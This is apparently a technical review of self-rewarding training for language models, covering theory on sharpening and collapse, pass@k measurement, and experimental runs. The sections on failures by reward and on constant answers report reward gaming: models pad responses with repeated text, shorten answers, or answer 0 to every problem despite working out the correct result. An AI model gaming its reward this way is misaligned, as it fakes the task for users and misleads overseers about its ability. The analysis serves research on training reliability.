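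In *RL Starts before RL* (2026), a base text model has a pass@1 of 18.4% and a pass@64 of 80.4%. If its chance of answering correctly were 18.4% on every question, eight samples would be enough to reach 80%. The model needed 64 because the questions differ widely in difficulty, and for about a fifth of them even 64 samples contained no correct answer. As with κ, the average doesn't show that the model has almost no chance on some prompts.

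With a larger k, the test detects rarer correct answers, but its results are harder to interpret. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses 1,024 samples per question and finds that a Qwen base model covers 23 of the 30 questions on AIME 2025 and a Gemma model covers 20. A question counts as covered if at least one of the 1,024 responses is correct. If the model's true success rate on a question were 1 in 1,024, a second run of the same size would have a 37% chance of producing no correct response. Even when a run produces no correct responses, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, so small differences in coverage may be due to chance.

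Lucky guesses can also inflate coverage. Random guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options is almost certain to produce the right answer at least once in 50 attempts, so the high coverage that Huang and colleagues report on multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks is weak evidence of the models' ability. For questions with open answers, one can read the reasoning to check whether a correct answer was a guess. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) did this for 25 questions that a base model seldom answered correctly, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

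The choice of k can change which model scores higher. In the same paper, models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers beat their base models at k = 1, but the base models overtake them as k grows. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model is about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. The trained model is better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model gives an outside checker more questions on which it can find a correct response. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds a milder pattern for factual recall. After reinforcement learning, one or two samples do as well as 16 or 32 did before, and the gap between the models before and after training narrows considerably by k = 256. This suggests that the model could already produce many of the facts before training.

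A model with high pass@k can still be unsafe to train on its own majority votes. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.05 and one wrong answer has probability 0.60. Pass@64 is 96%, yet the wrong answer is the most frequent one in practically every set of 64 samples. For a voting loop, a more relevant measure of the starting model is the share of questions on which its most frequent answer is correct, along with the margin by which that answer leads.

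Coverage also isn't enough to predict how well a model will respond to training in general. *RL Starts before RL* compares the base text model with a distilled version, which was first trained to match a teacher model's probabilities on its own responses. Their pass@64 was almost the same, at 80.4% for the base model and 80.0% for the distilled one, but after reinforcement learning the base model averaged 51.9 on the benchmarks and the distilled one 59.2. He et al. test starting models more directly by running self-rewarding training and counting the steps before the model collapses.

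### Error thresholds for classifiers

Older theorems about classifiers do take correctness into account. They show that self-training improves on the classifier that supplies the initial pseudo-labels if that classifier's error rate is below some threshold.

In *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) study two equally common classes of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ. The points scatter around each centre equally in all directions, become sparser with distance, and seldom land very far away. A linear classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary through the origin. Each training step uses the classifier to label a fresh batch of points, adjusts the boundary to increase the classifier's confidence in those labels, and rescales the weights so they cannot simply grow.

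If the first labeller's error is at most a constant C_err, roughly d/ε² unlabelled points are enough to bring the error within ε of the lowest any classifier could achieve. While the error is below C_err, correct pseudo-labels turn the boundary towards its ideal direction more than wrong ones turn it away, so the boundary improves and the error stays below C_err for the next step.

The threshold that the proof requires is

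C_err = R² / (72 C_ℓ U′)

Here C_ℓ depends on the loss function, and R and U′ describe how densely the points cluster. Every two-dimensional projection of the scatter must have a density of at least 1/U′ within distance R of its centre. For Gaussian scatter and an exponential loss, the most favourable values give a threshold of about 0.16%, so the "weak learner" in the paper's title would have to label more than 99.8% of points correctly. If each centre is only one standard deviation from the boundary, even the best classifier is wrong 16% of the time, and no labeller can meet the condition. Frei and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can be impossible to meet when the classes overlap. The condition is sufficient but has not been shown to be necessary, so self-training may well succeed from much worse starting models.

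The loss depends on how far each point is from the boundary but not on which side has which label, so if we reverse every label of the first classifier, training follows the mirror image of its original path. In the Gaussian case, a labeller that is wrong on more than 99.84% of points therefore produces a classifier close to the worst possible one, and just as confident as the best one. Frei and colleagues get a good first labeller from real labels. For well-separated classes, the number of labelled examples they need is proportional to d, however small ε is.

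Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, extend this kind of result to neural networks and to more than two classes. They treat two examples as neighbours if small changes, such as cropping a photograph, can make them nearly coincide. They then make two assumptions about the data:

- Expansion: within a class, any sufficiently small set of examples has a neighbourhood at least c times as probable as the set itself, with c greater than 1, or else the neighbourhood covers the whole class.
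- Separation: examples from different classes are rarely neighbours.

Training must also penalise the network for giving neighbours different labels. By expansion, the examples in a class that the first labeller got wrong have correctly labelled neighbours with at least c − 1 times their total probability. The penalty pushes the network to give the mislabelled examples and these neighbours the same label, which will be the correct one if the neighbours sufficiently outweigh the mistakes. The theorem about pseudo-labels requires the first labeller to be wrong on less than a third of each class, and c to be greater than 3.

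Wei and colleagues also show that, under similar assumptions, a network can learn to sort examples into the true classes without a first labeller. It still needs true labels to learn which class has which name.

*Self-Training* (2022), a survey of the field, gives a weaker guarantee for linear classifiers. If each label is wrong with probability below one half, the guarantee is only that adding unlabelled data does not make the first classifier worse.

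These results do not carry over directly to a language model that answers open questions. A classifier uses the same few labels for many examples, so correctly labelled photographs of cats can help correct a mislabelled one. But 408 is the right answer to very few prompts, and similar multiplications have different answers. The theorems of Huang and colleagues and of Fu and colleagues make no assumption about how often the mode is correct, so they contain no error threshold for a starting model.

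## Whether repeated rounds overcome a poor start

Sharpening a diffuse model in a single round takes many samples, because the number needed grows with κ. But developers seldom stop after one round, and each round usually starts from a more confident model than the one before. Fu and colleagues conclude in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that the effect of a poor starting model therefore fades exponentially over the rounds, until only the number of samples per round matters. If so, developers could start with almost any model.

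Their theorem does not show that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. It assumes a minimum level of confidence in every round, including for the starting model, which excludes the starting models the argument is about. Even if this were fixed, the theorem would cover only confidence, so it would not show that repeated rounds help a model that starts out confidently wrong.

### The case for recovery

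Fu and colleagues analyse T rounds of training with n samples in each, using log-probability as the self-reward. They bound the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own mode a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

where κ₀ is the condition number of the starting model, γ is the smallest margin between first and second place, and c is the lowest probability that the model gives its mode on any prompt in any round. The theorem also requires β to be no larger than roughly 1/√n.

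Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀. Each extra round divides that term by √(1 + √(nc)), which is about 8.5 if n = 10,000 and c = 0.5. The first term stays the same in every round, and Fu and colleagues interpret it as an error floor that does not depend on the starting model.

The proof follows κ from one round to the next. In simplified form, its central inequality is

κ_new ≤ M + K√κ_old

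where M = 1 + 1/c, and K gets smaller as n grows. Because the old value enters only through its square root, a huge κ should shrink fast. With M = 3, K = 1 and κ₀ = 10,000, the bound falls to 103 after one round, then to 13.1, 6.6 and 5.6, and it settles near 5.3. Mathematicians call this a contraction, since each step reduces the distance to the settling point by at least a constant factor. Fu and colleagues estimate that factor at 1/(1 + √(nc)) and calculate that the starting model stops mattering after about

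T = log(cκ₀) / log(1 + √(nc))

rounds. With κ₀ = 10,000, n = 10,000 and c = 0.5, this comes to two rounds. Raising κ₀ to 100 million only increases it to about four.

Fu and colleagues also prove a version for linear softmax models, which compute the probability of a response from a weighted sum of d features. This bound has an extra factor that grows with d, though they can replace d with a logarithmic term if a few directions account for most of the variation in the features. The terms in the brackets are unchanged, so any fault in them also affects this bound.

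### Why the theorem excludes a poor start

The calculation above combined c = 0.5 with κ₀ = 10,000, which is impossible because c is a minimum over all rounds, including the starting model as round 0. If c = 0.5, the starting model already gives its mode a probability of at least 0.5 on every prompt, so κ₀ is at most 2.

The same holds for any value of c. On every prompt, 1 divided by the modal probability is at most 1/c, so the average, κ₀, is also at most 1/c. The product cκ₀ therefore never exceeds 1, and its logarithm is never positive. Taken literally, the formula for T always gives zero or a negative number of rounds.

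The error bound has the same defect. Since κ₀ is at most 1/c, the "fixed" term 1/√c is at least as large as √κ₀. The sum in the brackets therefore lies between 1/√c and 2/√c after one round and approaches 1/√c as the number of rounds grows. Even unlimited training can at most halve the bound, and this is not a meaningful improvement because the theorem is stated only up to constant factors. The bound still depends on the starting model through c.

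In the earlier example, the model's mode has probability 0.5 on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest. Its κ₀ is about 10,000, so √κ₀ is about 100. Its c is at most one in a million, so 1/√c is at least 1,000. Extra rounds therefore remove a part of the error bound that is at most a tenth the size of the part they leave.

The inequality for κ is no more informative. By assumption, κ is at most 1/c in every round, but the right-hand side of the inequality is always at least 1 + 1/c, so the derived limit is weaker than the assumed one. With M = 3 and K = 1, the largest permissible κ₀ is 2, and from there the bound rises to 4.4, 5.1 and 5.3. Fu and colleagues prove the contraction only for starting values above the settling point, and no permissible starting value is above it.

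The appendix makes an even stronger assumption: every possible response, not only the mode, has a probability of at least c. For 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000, c could then be no larger than about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. This is easier to fix, because the proof uses the assumption only to bound the modal probability, but the fix would not remove the circular treatment of κ₀.

A model that always answers 398 gets a perfect score on the theorem's measure of error, as it does on κ. Fu and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a "theoretical safeguard against model collapse", in which a flawed model amplifies its own biases.

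### What exact iteration does

If training always reached the exact solution, without sampling error, each round with a log-probability reward would raise the response probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β (squaring them at β = 1) and renormalise them, as Huang and colleagues show. After k rounds, the power would be (1 + 1/β)^k. This preserves the order of the responses, so whichever is most likely at the start would still be most likely after any number of rounds.

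The table follows three answers with β = 1, treating each as a single response.

| Rounds completed | Power applied to the original probabilities | Wrong answer (398) | Right answer (408) | Third answer | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.355 | 0.18 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.0005 | 1.12 |

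The right answer gains slightly in the first round, because both leading answers take probability from the third. This effect is much larger when a model spreads its probability over many answers. For example, if a model gives a wrong answer 5% probability, the right answer 4%, and 91 other answers 1% each, the probability of the right answer rises to 12% and 26% in the first two rounds, then falls to 14% and 3% in the next two. Over the four rounds, κ falls steadily from 20 to 1.03. Accuracy rises more than sixfold in the first two rounds even though the model's most likely answer is wrong throughout. An early rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has overcome a poor start.

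Exact iteration does cure diffuseness, and quickly. If the mode has probability p and every other response is less probable by a factor of at least e^γ, the mode's probability reaches 1 − δ once the power is at least

1 + ln(1/(pδ)) / γ

If a mode has a probability of one in a million and is twice as likely as any rival, bringing it to 90% requires a power of about 24, which takes five rounds at β = 1.

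However, a single round with a smaller β has the same effect as several rounds. Five rounds at β = 1 apply a power of 32, and so does one round at β = 1/31. The theorem's condition on β already requires very strong sharpening. With n = 10,000, β must be around 0.01, so the first round alone applies a power of about 101. In the example with three answers, that reduces the right answer's probability to roughly one in 700,000.

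In a linear softmax model, the exact update multiplies the weight vector by 1 + 1/β. Each round lengthens the vector without changing its direction, so the ranking of responses to each prompt stays the same.

### What a proof of recovery would need

If exact updates gain nothing from repetition, any benefit must come from drawing a finite number of samples. Such a benefit is plausible. A hundred draws miss a response that has probability 0.001 about 90% of the time. If one round could raise that probability to 0.01, the next hundred draws would miss it only 37% of the time. Each round would reduce the number of samples the next one needs, and several small rounds might succeed where one round of the same total size would fail.

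To prove this, one would have to start from a model with a very small modal probability and show that training raises it. Fu and colleagues assume what needs proving, that this probability stays above a lower limit throughout training. The proof would also have to track which response becomes the most likely. Their theorem concerns the final model's mode, so its conclusion would still hold if another response overtook the original mode through sampling luck. A conclusion about accuracy would need a further assumption about how often the mode is correct.

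The setting that Fu and colleagues use also presents an obstacle to proving recovery. It builds on the framework of Huang and colleagues, in which the learner can access the starting model only through sampled responses and their probabilities. From the second round on, the loop samples from a model it has trained itself, so those samples add no information about the starting model. In the worst case, whether the loop can find the original mode therefore depends only on the samples from the first round. If there were too few, later rounds can make the model confident, but they can't reliably make it confident in the original mode.

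Real networks are less restricted, because training adjusts the existing weights instead of building a new model from the samples alone. The updated model keeps most of what the old one learnt, and sampling from it may bring out more of this knowledge. Only experiments can show whether that is enough to overcome a poor start.

Later theories of repeated training start from different assumptions and do not fill the gap. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) models each round as training on the responses that pass a reward test. A better model gets more responses accepted, which gives it more training data and can improve it further, until the gains level off. The guarantee becomes stronger with more questions and more answers per question. A starting model that seldom passes the test has little to learn from. But because a reward verifies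 the responses, the loop has a source of information that self-scoring lacks.

Recovery can also be extremely slow. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) constructs a case with K possible responses in which the model first concentrates on one that is not the target. The number of steps it then needs to reach the target grows at least in proportion to 1/x^(K−1), where x is a small quantity describing the starting conditions. With five responses, making x ten times smaller multiplies this minimum by 10,000. The setting differs from that of Fu and colleagues, but the result is a reason not to expect the number of rounds to grow only logarithmically.

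Another approach rewards coherence. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) trains a model to give consistent outputs when the input changes in ways that should not affect the task, such as asking for 17 × 24 instead of 24 × 17. Under the paper's assumptions, repeatedly increasing coherence improves the model monotonically, as measured by a Bregman divergence, a kind of statistical distance. Intuitively, the true answers are coherent, so moving to the nearest coherent model need not take the model further from them. But a model that wrongly answers 398 to both questions is already coherent on this pair, so enforcing coherence between them does not correct the error.

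*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that, among methods that favour answers with short descriptions, using the pretrained model to measure description length optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The paper acknowledges that this result does not describe typical performance and that its experiments do not directly compare the method with competing methods. Neither coherence result shows that a model escapes a wrong answer that it gives consistently.

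### Five rounds without a reward

Training on unscored responses provides a useful baseline for judging what repetition achieves. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on all its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. They then tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions outside the training set.

In theory, if a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the updates should cancel out on average, because each response appears in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. Accuracy did stay almost the same, moving from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the model became more confident, and the entropy of its generated answers fell by 60% between the first and fifth sets of training answers.

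Sumit and colleagues traced this to two ordinary training choices. They trained on every answer twice, which pulls the model towards the answers it happened to draw. They also used top-p sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens, so the samples were already more concentrated than the model's own distribution. When they trained on each answer once and sampled without the cutoff, entropy stayed flat. They ran this combination with only one random seed, but the result agrees with the calculation.

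As the model became more confident, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the fifth of test questions where it was most confident. In a variant run with one seed, training only on the more confident half of the answers made the overconfidence worse. This small experiment suggests that repetition does not correct a model by itself. It also means that a self-rewarding loop may sharpen faster than expected from its reward alone.

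### Why written verdicts could be different

The theory above assumes that the reward is the model's log-probability. When a model instead writes an evaluation of each response, the reward can rank responses differently than their probabilities do, so training can change which response is most likely.

In the earlier example with three answers, the model initially gives 398 a slightly higher probability than 408. If its written verdicts score 408 one point above the others, the exact update with β = 1 raises the probability of 408 to 0.59 and lowers that of 398 to 0.25. One round therefore makes the right answer the most probable. If the model gave the extra point to 398 instead, that answer's lead would grow, as it does under majority voting. Here the result depends mainly on how well the model judges, which κ does not measure. The probabilities still matter because the model can only judge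 responses it produces.

A model may judge answers better than it writes them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model learns from its own preference judgements. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) hypothesises that this works because pretraining on internet text encodes human values as directions in the model's internal representation, and a prompt that lists principles brings them out when the model judges. In Young's linear model, the benefit depends on how well the direction that the prompt selects correlates with the desired values. The argument is about values, not arithmetic, but it shows how a model's judgements could draw on knowledge that its ordinary responses do not express.

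This makes recovery from a poor start possible in principle but not likely, because the same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts, so an error in one may well appear in the other.

### The first results, and their limits

Fu and colleagues say the experiments of Yuan and colleagues agree with their theory, showing rapid early gains followed by a plateau. But the win rate rose by similar amounts both times, 5.4 and 5.1 points, which is not a plateau. Win rates also don't measure κ. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first model came from ordinary training on human-written data, so the model trained on its own verdicts only twice.

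The model's judgments improved a little over the self-rewarding rounds. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of response pairs before the first round to 80.4% after it and 81.7% after the second. A much larger increase, from 65.1% to 78.7%, came earlier, from training on the human-filtered grading examples. The loop therefore started with a fairly good judge, so the experiment shows little about loops that start with a poor one.

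Yuan and colleagues also used Claude 2, a model from another company, to help decide when to stop training. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each checkpoint's responses with those of the previous one. A fully closed loop would not have this protection against training for too long.

Other measurements got worse as the win rate rose. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 60.3% to 59.3% and then 57.7%, and accuracy on factual questions from Natural Questions fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. The average response grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and the extra length may have biased the GPT-4 judge in the later models' favor. People also preferred the later models, but that test covered only 50 instructions and the annotators were the researchers themselves, though they did not know which model had written each response.

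### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the experiment with the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four rounds. It also changed the selection of training pairs by preferring the shortest of several responses with similar scores, so that the model would not learn to write ever longer responses.

With this change, ordinary self-rewarding raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo to 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% over the four rounds. The last round added only 0.6 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, the score fell from 28.2% to 27.3% in the last round, which is within the margin of error of about two points either way.

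The researchers suspected that the loop stalled because it trained the model to answer but not to judge, so they added a third role, the meta-judge. In each round, the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every response 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers picked the response whose 11 scores differed most. The same model, acting as meta-judge, then compared pairs of judgements of that response and chose the better one in each pair. The researchers trained the model to prefer the winning judgements as well as the winning responses.

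The win rate reached 39.4% after four rounds, and the last round added four points. But the meta-judge developed a bias toward higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. The average score the judge gave to a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. With most scores near the maximum, the judge had less room to tell good responses from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and then continued with the responses alone.

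It is unclear how much the judge improved. The researchers measured how often its choices agreed with those of a stronger GPT-4 model. When the pairs came from each model's own highest- and lowest-rated responses, agreement was five to seven points higher with meta-rewarding than with ordinary self-rewarding in the first two rounds, but about 64% for both in the fourth. When GPT-4 chose the pairs, agreement after four rounds was 57% with meta-rewarding and 53% without, compared with 56% for the original model. With only 170 pairs, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

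The final model was only slightly better at mathematics than the original. When the researchers used a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters to choose the pairs, the win rate after the first round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for meta-rewarding, perhaps because the reward model favoured long responses.

### Comparing successive judges

Meta-rewarding tries to improve the judge, while *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the judge's decisions less weight when they seem unreliable. Wang, He and colleagues observed that the gains from self-rewarding can fade after a few rounds in models of around seven billion parameters, and they suspected that small errors in the rewards accumulate. When two responses are about equally good, the loop still has to label one as better, and DPO then trains the model to prefer it as if the label were certain.

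Wang and colleagues considered written verdicts too demanding for models of this size, so they ranked responses by how much higher their log-probability was under the trained model than under a reference model. The labels therefore always favour the responses whose log-probability training has already raised most. Wang and colleagues also show that alternating between labelling and training in this way converges, because each step lowers the same loss, so the result holds whether or not the labels are right.

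CREAM has the current model and the previous round's model rank the same responses and measures how far they agree. If the agreement is C, the training loss gives weight C to the current model's label and 1 − C to the opposite label. With an ordinary label, DPO can always lower its loss by making the model prefer the winner more strongly, but with C = 0.7, the loss is lowest when the model's implied preference for the winner is 70% and rises beyond that.

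In tests on GSM8K with Llama-3, accuracy under the plain method fell from 78.4% to 78.0% and then 77.5%, while with CREAM it rose to 81.0% and then 81.7%. This is better evidence than a win rate because the problems have checkable answers, but it does not show recovery from a poor start, since the model already solved more than three-quarters of them. Agreement between rounds also cannot reveal an error that both models share. If both rank 398 above 408, C is 1 and the method trains on the wrong label at full strength.

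### Newer loops with more rounds

*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) accepts that a single round is limited by the data and supervision that the starting model can provide. To get past this limit, it trains a student model using a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher writes new problems, checks them and guides the student's answers token by token. As the student improves, the teacher should also improve, writing better problems and letting fewer faulty ones through.

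The averaging is meant to pass on to the teacher only improvements that persist across many batches. This is a sensible way to reduce the noise from any single batch, and it might have helped in the majority-vote runs where the winning answer kept changing. But systematic errors also persist across batches, so if the student consistently learns the wrong answer 398, the teacher will learn it too.

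More rounds can also reduce the variety of what a model tries. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which a model learns to choose which parts of its own network to update when it takes in new information. The model repeatedly trains on the choices that earned the highest reward, though the loop does not use written verdicts. The main experiments stop after two rounds. When runs continued for two more, the number of distinct choices per 100 fell from 82 to 5 in one configuration and from 85 to 33 in another. In a third configuration, accuracy collapsed to 6.7% in round three.

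The researchers therefore treat the second round as an early stopping point. A developer can count distinct choices without knowing the correct answers, but a drop in that count would have been a poor signal to stop here. In the first two configurations, accuracy was highest in the last round, when variety was lowest.

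## What training runs show about gains, collapse and the starting model

In experiments, accuracy usually rises early in self-rewarding training and then falls. He and colleagues document this most thoroughly, in runs that trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own majority votes. Base models have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each training step used eight responses to each of 64 problems from DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems.

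The model at first kept up with a copy trained on the true answers, then declined. He and colleagues varied four settings for each of five self-rewards to see whether better choices would prevent this, but nearly every choice eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable choices combined, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

One influential setting was the mini-batch size, the number of problems used for each update of the model's weights. Training was most stable when each update used all 64 problems in a step, and it collapsed within 20 steps when each update used one. He et al. attribute the collapse to stale rewards, because later updates in a step rely on votes from a model that earlier updates have already changed. But a step with one problem per update contains 64 updates, so 20 steps contain 1,280, about as many as the longest-lasting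 run made before it collapsed. The number of updates may therefore explain much of the difference.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw a similar rise and fall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model with extra mathematical pretraining. When they trained it on DAPO with majority votes, its accuracy on other competition problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about twice the starting accuracy and three-quarters of what training on true answers achieved. On an easier set of 12,000 problems, majority voting matched the best result from training on true answers, and accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes through the set. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small labelled sample could show when to stop.

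### What the early gain consists of

Some of the early gain has little to do with mathematics. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several small models on 7,500 problems with three rewards based on confidence. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. They sorted Qwen2.5-3B's responses to about 500 test problems by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format.

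| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A test that accepts only correctly formatted answers would show an improvement from 260 to 288 in the first 20 steps, although the model solved two fewer problems. After 40 steps, the score was back where it began, and the model solved 30 fewer problems than at the start. (Zhang and colleagues give the last total as 235, but in their own breakdown that is the number of wrong answers.)

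They link the later decline to less frequent use of words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of such words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps. A model that reconsiders less often could well make more mistakes, but the two trends might also have a common cause.

Other gains are harder to attribute to formatting. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Before training, a vote over 1,024 responses was 50.8% accurate. After training, single responses were 68.1% accurate. If training had only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, single responses could at best have matched the original vote. However, the difference is about five problems. Zuo and colleagues reached only 40.2% with the same method, model and test, so the size of the gain depends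 heavily on the setup.

### How the failures differ by reward

When He and colleagues compared five self-rewards, each with its own tuned settings, the model failed in three ways. With majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly and did not collapse during the first pass through the data.

With the probability of the whole response as the reward, the responses became very short, because every extra token lowers that probability.

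Averaging over the tokens removes this penalty, but with average entropy or average log-probability as the reward, the model began to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the next copy is easy to predict, so it raises the reward. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with probability 0.8 each, giving an average log-probability of −0.22. Adding 900 tokens of repeated text with probability 0.999 each raises the average to −0.02 without improving the answer.

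Self-certainty does not always produce a slow decline. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that it led to collapse in every combination of model and subject they tried. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their most robust model, collapsed after about 200 training steps on mathematics. Training settings and starting models appear to matter as much as the choice of reward.

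### The same answer to every question

Majority voting compares responses to the same question, so a model can earn the full reward by giving one answer to every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could do this by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

Rahman and colleagues later saw this happen in science when they trained Qwen2.5-3B by majority vote on physics, chemistry and biology problems. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to every problem and earning a reward of 1. In one of the two responses they print, the model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derives the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answers 0. In these two cases, at least, the model could still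 solve the problem but didn't give the solution as its final answer.

After Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed, Shafayat and colleagues found that it wrote nearly random text instead of reasoning, followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. They point out that a constant answer is an optimal solution under this reward. Answering every question correctly is also optimal, since both produce unanimous votes. Which one the model learns depends on which is easier, and on hard problems a constant answer may be much easier.

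To test this, they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. They selected these problems either by the model's success rate or, without using true answers, by the share of votes the leading answer received. Either way, the model kept improving for three passes, or about 1,090 steps, well beyond the point where it had begun to decline on the full set. Using fewer problems may also have helped.

Shafayat and colleagues also took the majority votes once, from the original model, and used them as fixed labels throughout training. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the ordinary loop's. Fixed labels remove the incentive to give every question the same answer, because answering 0 earns a reward only on questions whose label is already 0.

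Models can tolerate many wrong labels if the labels stay fixed. Rahman and colleagues replaced some true answers with the model's own most common wrong answers. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models did worse once half were wrong. The remaining true labels gave these models help that a self-rewarding loop lacks. Still, the results suggest that wrong votes do more damage when the model's next votes can reinforce them.

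### Which starting models last longer

A study by He and colleagues compared majority-vote training across 11 models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The Qwen models generally went longer without collapsing. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, collapsed by step 40. Fine-tuned versions of it lasted longer, but all eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by about step 200, but a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, remained stable throughout.

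Fine-tuning does not always help, though. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached unanimous votes by step 180, as the base version did. Extra pretraining on mathematics made the Qwen model far more stable but only delayed the collapse of a Llama model.

Zhang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about base models, since theirs improved with confidence rewards while instruction-tuned models barely did. To study the difference, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in various proportions. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights improved clearly, but a 20% mixture and the instruction-tuned model itself hardly did. They conclude that models with higher entropy have more to gain, because the models that improved started with higher entropy.

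He and colleagues object that base models collapse soonest despite their high entropy. The two findings are compatible, because a base model that often gets the format wrong can improve quickly and still collapse early. An instruction-tuned model has already made many of the easy gains, so even training with true answers may add little. In tests by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76.4% to 78.2% on MATH-500 whether it was trained with majority votes or true labels.

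Prior training on the subject also appears to matter. Rahman and colleagues tested general-purpose Qwen models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. Only the math model improved under majority voting without later collapsing, and it did so on both mathematics and science. The experiment still depended partly on labels, because Rahman and colleagues had used true answers to select problems that each model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts.

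A larger model can fail sooner than a smaller one. In the runs by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B became unstable sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter model derived from Llama collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. They suggest that larger models learn errors in the votes faster. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and none of the 11 models had more than 8 billion parameters. The comparisons between families, types of fine-tuning and sizes also used only mathematics problems. They do not show how a leading model would behave, or what would happen on tasks without short answers.

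### Using the time to collapse as a test

He et al. propose using collapse to test the starting model. They run majority-vote training and record the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses for which the majority vote gives the same reward as the true answer would. A later collapse is supposed to indicate that the model will benefit more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers.

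They tried this on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Models that collapsed later also tended to gain more on AIME 2024 from one pass of training with true answers. Time of collapse looked more strongly related to these gains than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 was. But He and colleagues give no correlation coefficient when presenting this result, and seven models leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if the observed correlation were 0.9, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.99.

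In a faster version of the test, with one problem per update, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. The test may therefore separate poor candidates from good ones without reliably ranking the good ones.

He and colleagues estimate that the faster test needs 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for training them on true answers. This 5.6-fold reduction assumes 32 problems per step, and it would be 2.8-fold with their default of 64. The test's training needs no true answers, but measuring reward accuracy does, so a developer would need labels for at least a sample of the problems, although He and colleagues say the test needs none.

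Reward accuracy can be high even when the votes are wrong. Suppose three of eight responses to 17 × 24 give 398 and the other five give five different wrong answers. Because 398 wins the vote, those three responses are wrongly rewarded. The other five correctly get no reward, so reward accuracy is 5/8, although no response is correct. If all eight responses give 398, reward accuracy drops to zero. Reward accuracy therefore depends on how much the responses vary as well as on how often the votes are right.

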